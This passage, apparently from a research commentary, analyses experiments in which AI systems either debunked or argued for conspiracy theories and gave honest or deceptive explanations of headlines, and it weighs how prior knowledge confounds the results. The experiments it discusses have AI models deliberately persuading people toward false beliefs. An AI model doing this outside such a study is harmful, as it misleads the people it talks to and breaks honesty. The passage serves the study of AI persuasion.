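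Knowing one side's case better than the other's affects the comparison between honest and deceptive explanations. Participants in the conspiracy experiments were already familiar with their theory, since the researchers had asked them for reasons to believe and to doubt it. Their ratings of new information suggest that they had heard more of the debunking case beforehand, so the debunking AI may have had to use arguments they had already discounted or absorbed.

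No experiment seems to vary how much people know about a claim while keeping their starting ratings equal. The nearest evidence comes from a 15-item questionnaire on general belief in conspiracies, which Costello and colleagues gave before the chats. In Studies 1 to 3, people who scored higher responded less to debunking, relative to bunking. All of them had rated their own theory between 25 and 75, so a general outlook seems to affect persuasion even among people who are unsure about a particular claim. The near-tie between bunking and debunking therefore depends on who took part, and bunking would probably have had the larger effect in a more conspiratorial sample.

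The headline study measured knowledge only by self-rating. Danry and colleagues suggest, based on another interaction term (0.18, p = 0.02), that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more easily misled by deceptive explanations of false headlines. The sum of all the terms, however, shows that after a deceptive explanation, people one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.05 points less than average participants did.

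The gap between final ratings after deceptive and honest explanations measures how far the two together moved people. On false headlines, it was 0.96 points at average self-rated knowledge and 1.09 points one standard deviation higher. On true headlines, it was 1.34 and 1.38. The gap was therefore no smaller among people who rated their knowledge higher, but these figures don't compare people who started from the same belief rating. In the CHI version, Danry and colleagues also say that participants rated their knowledge after the AI's feedback. A convincing explanation could have made people feel better informed, which would link self-rated knowledge to belief even if prior knowledge made no difference.

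An experimenter could create the difference in knowledge by having half of the participants first read a balanced summary of the arguments, written to keep their average rating near 50%. If the summary reduced the effect of honest and deceptive explanations equally, firmness of belief would not bias the comparison. If it reduced one effect much more than the other, matching people on their ratings would not be enough to remove the bias.
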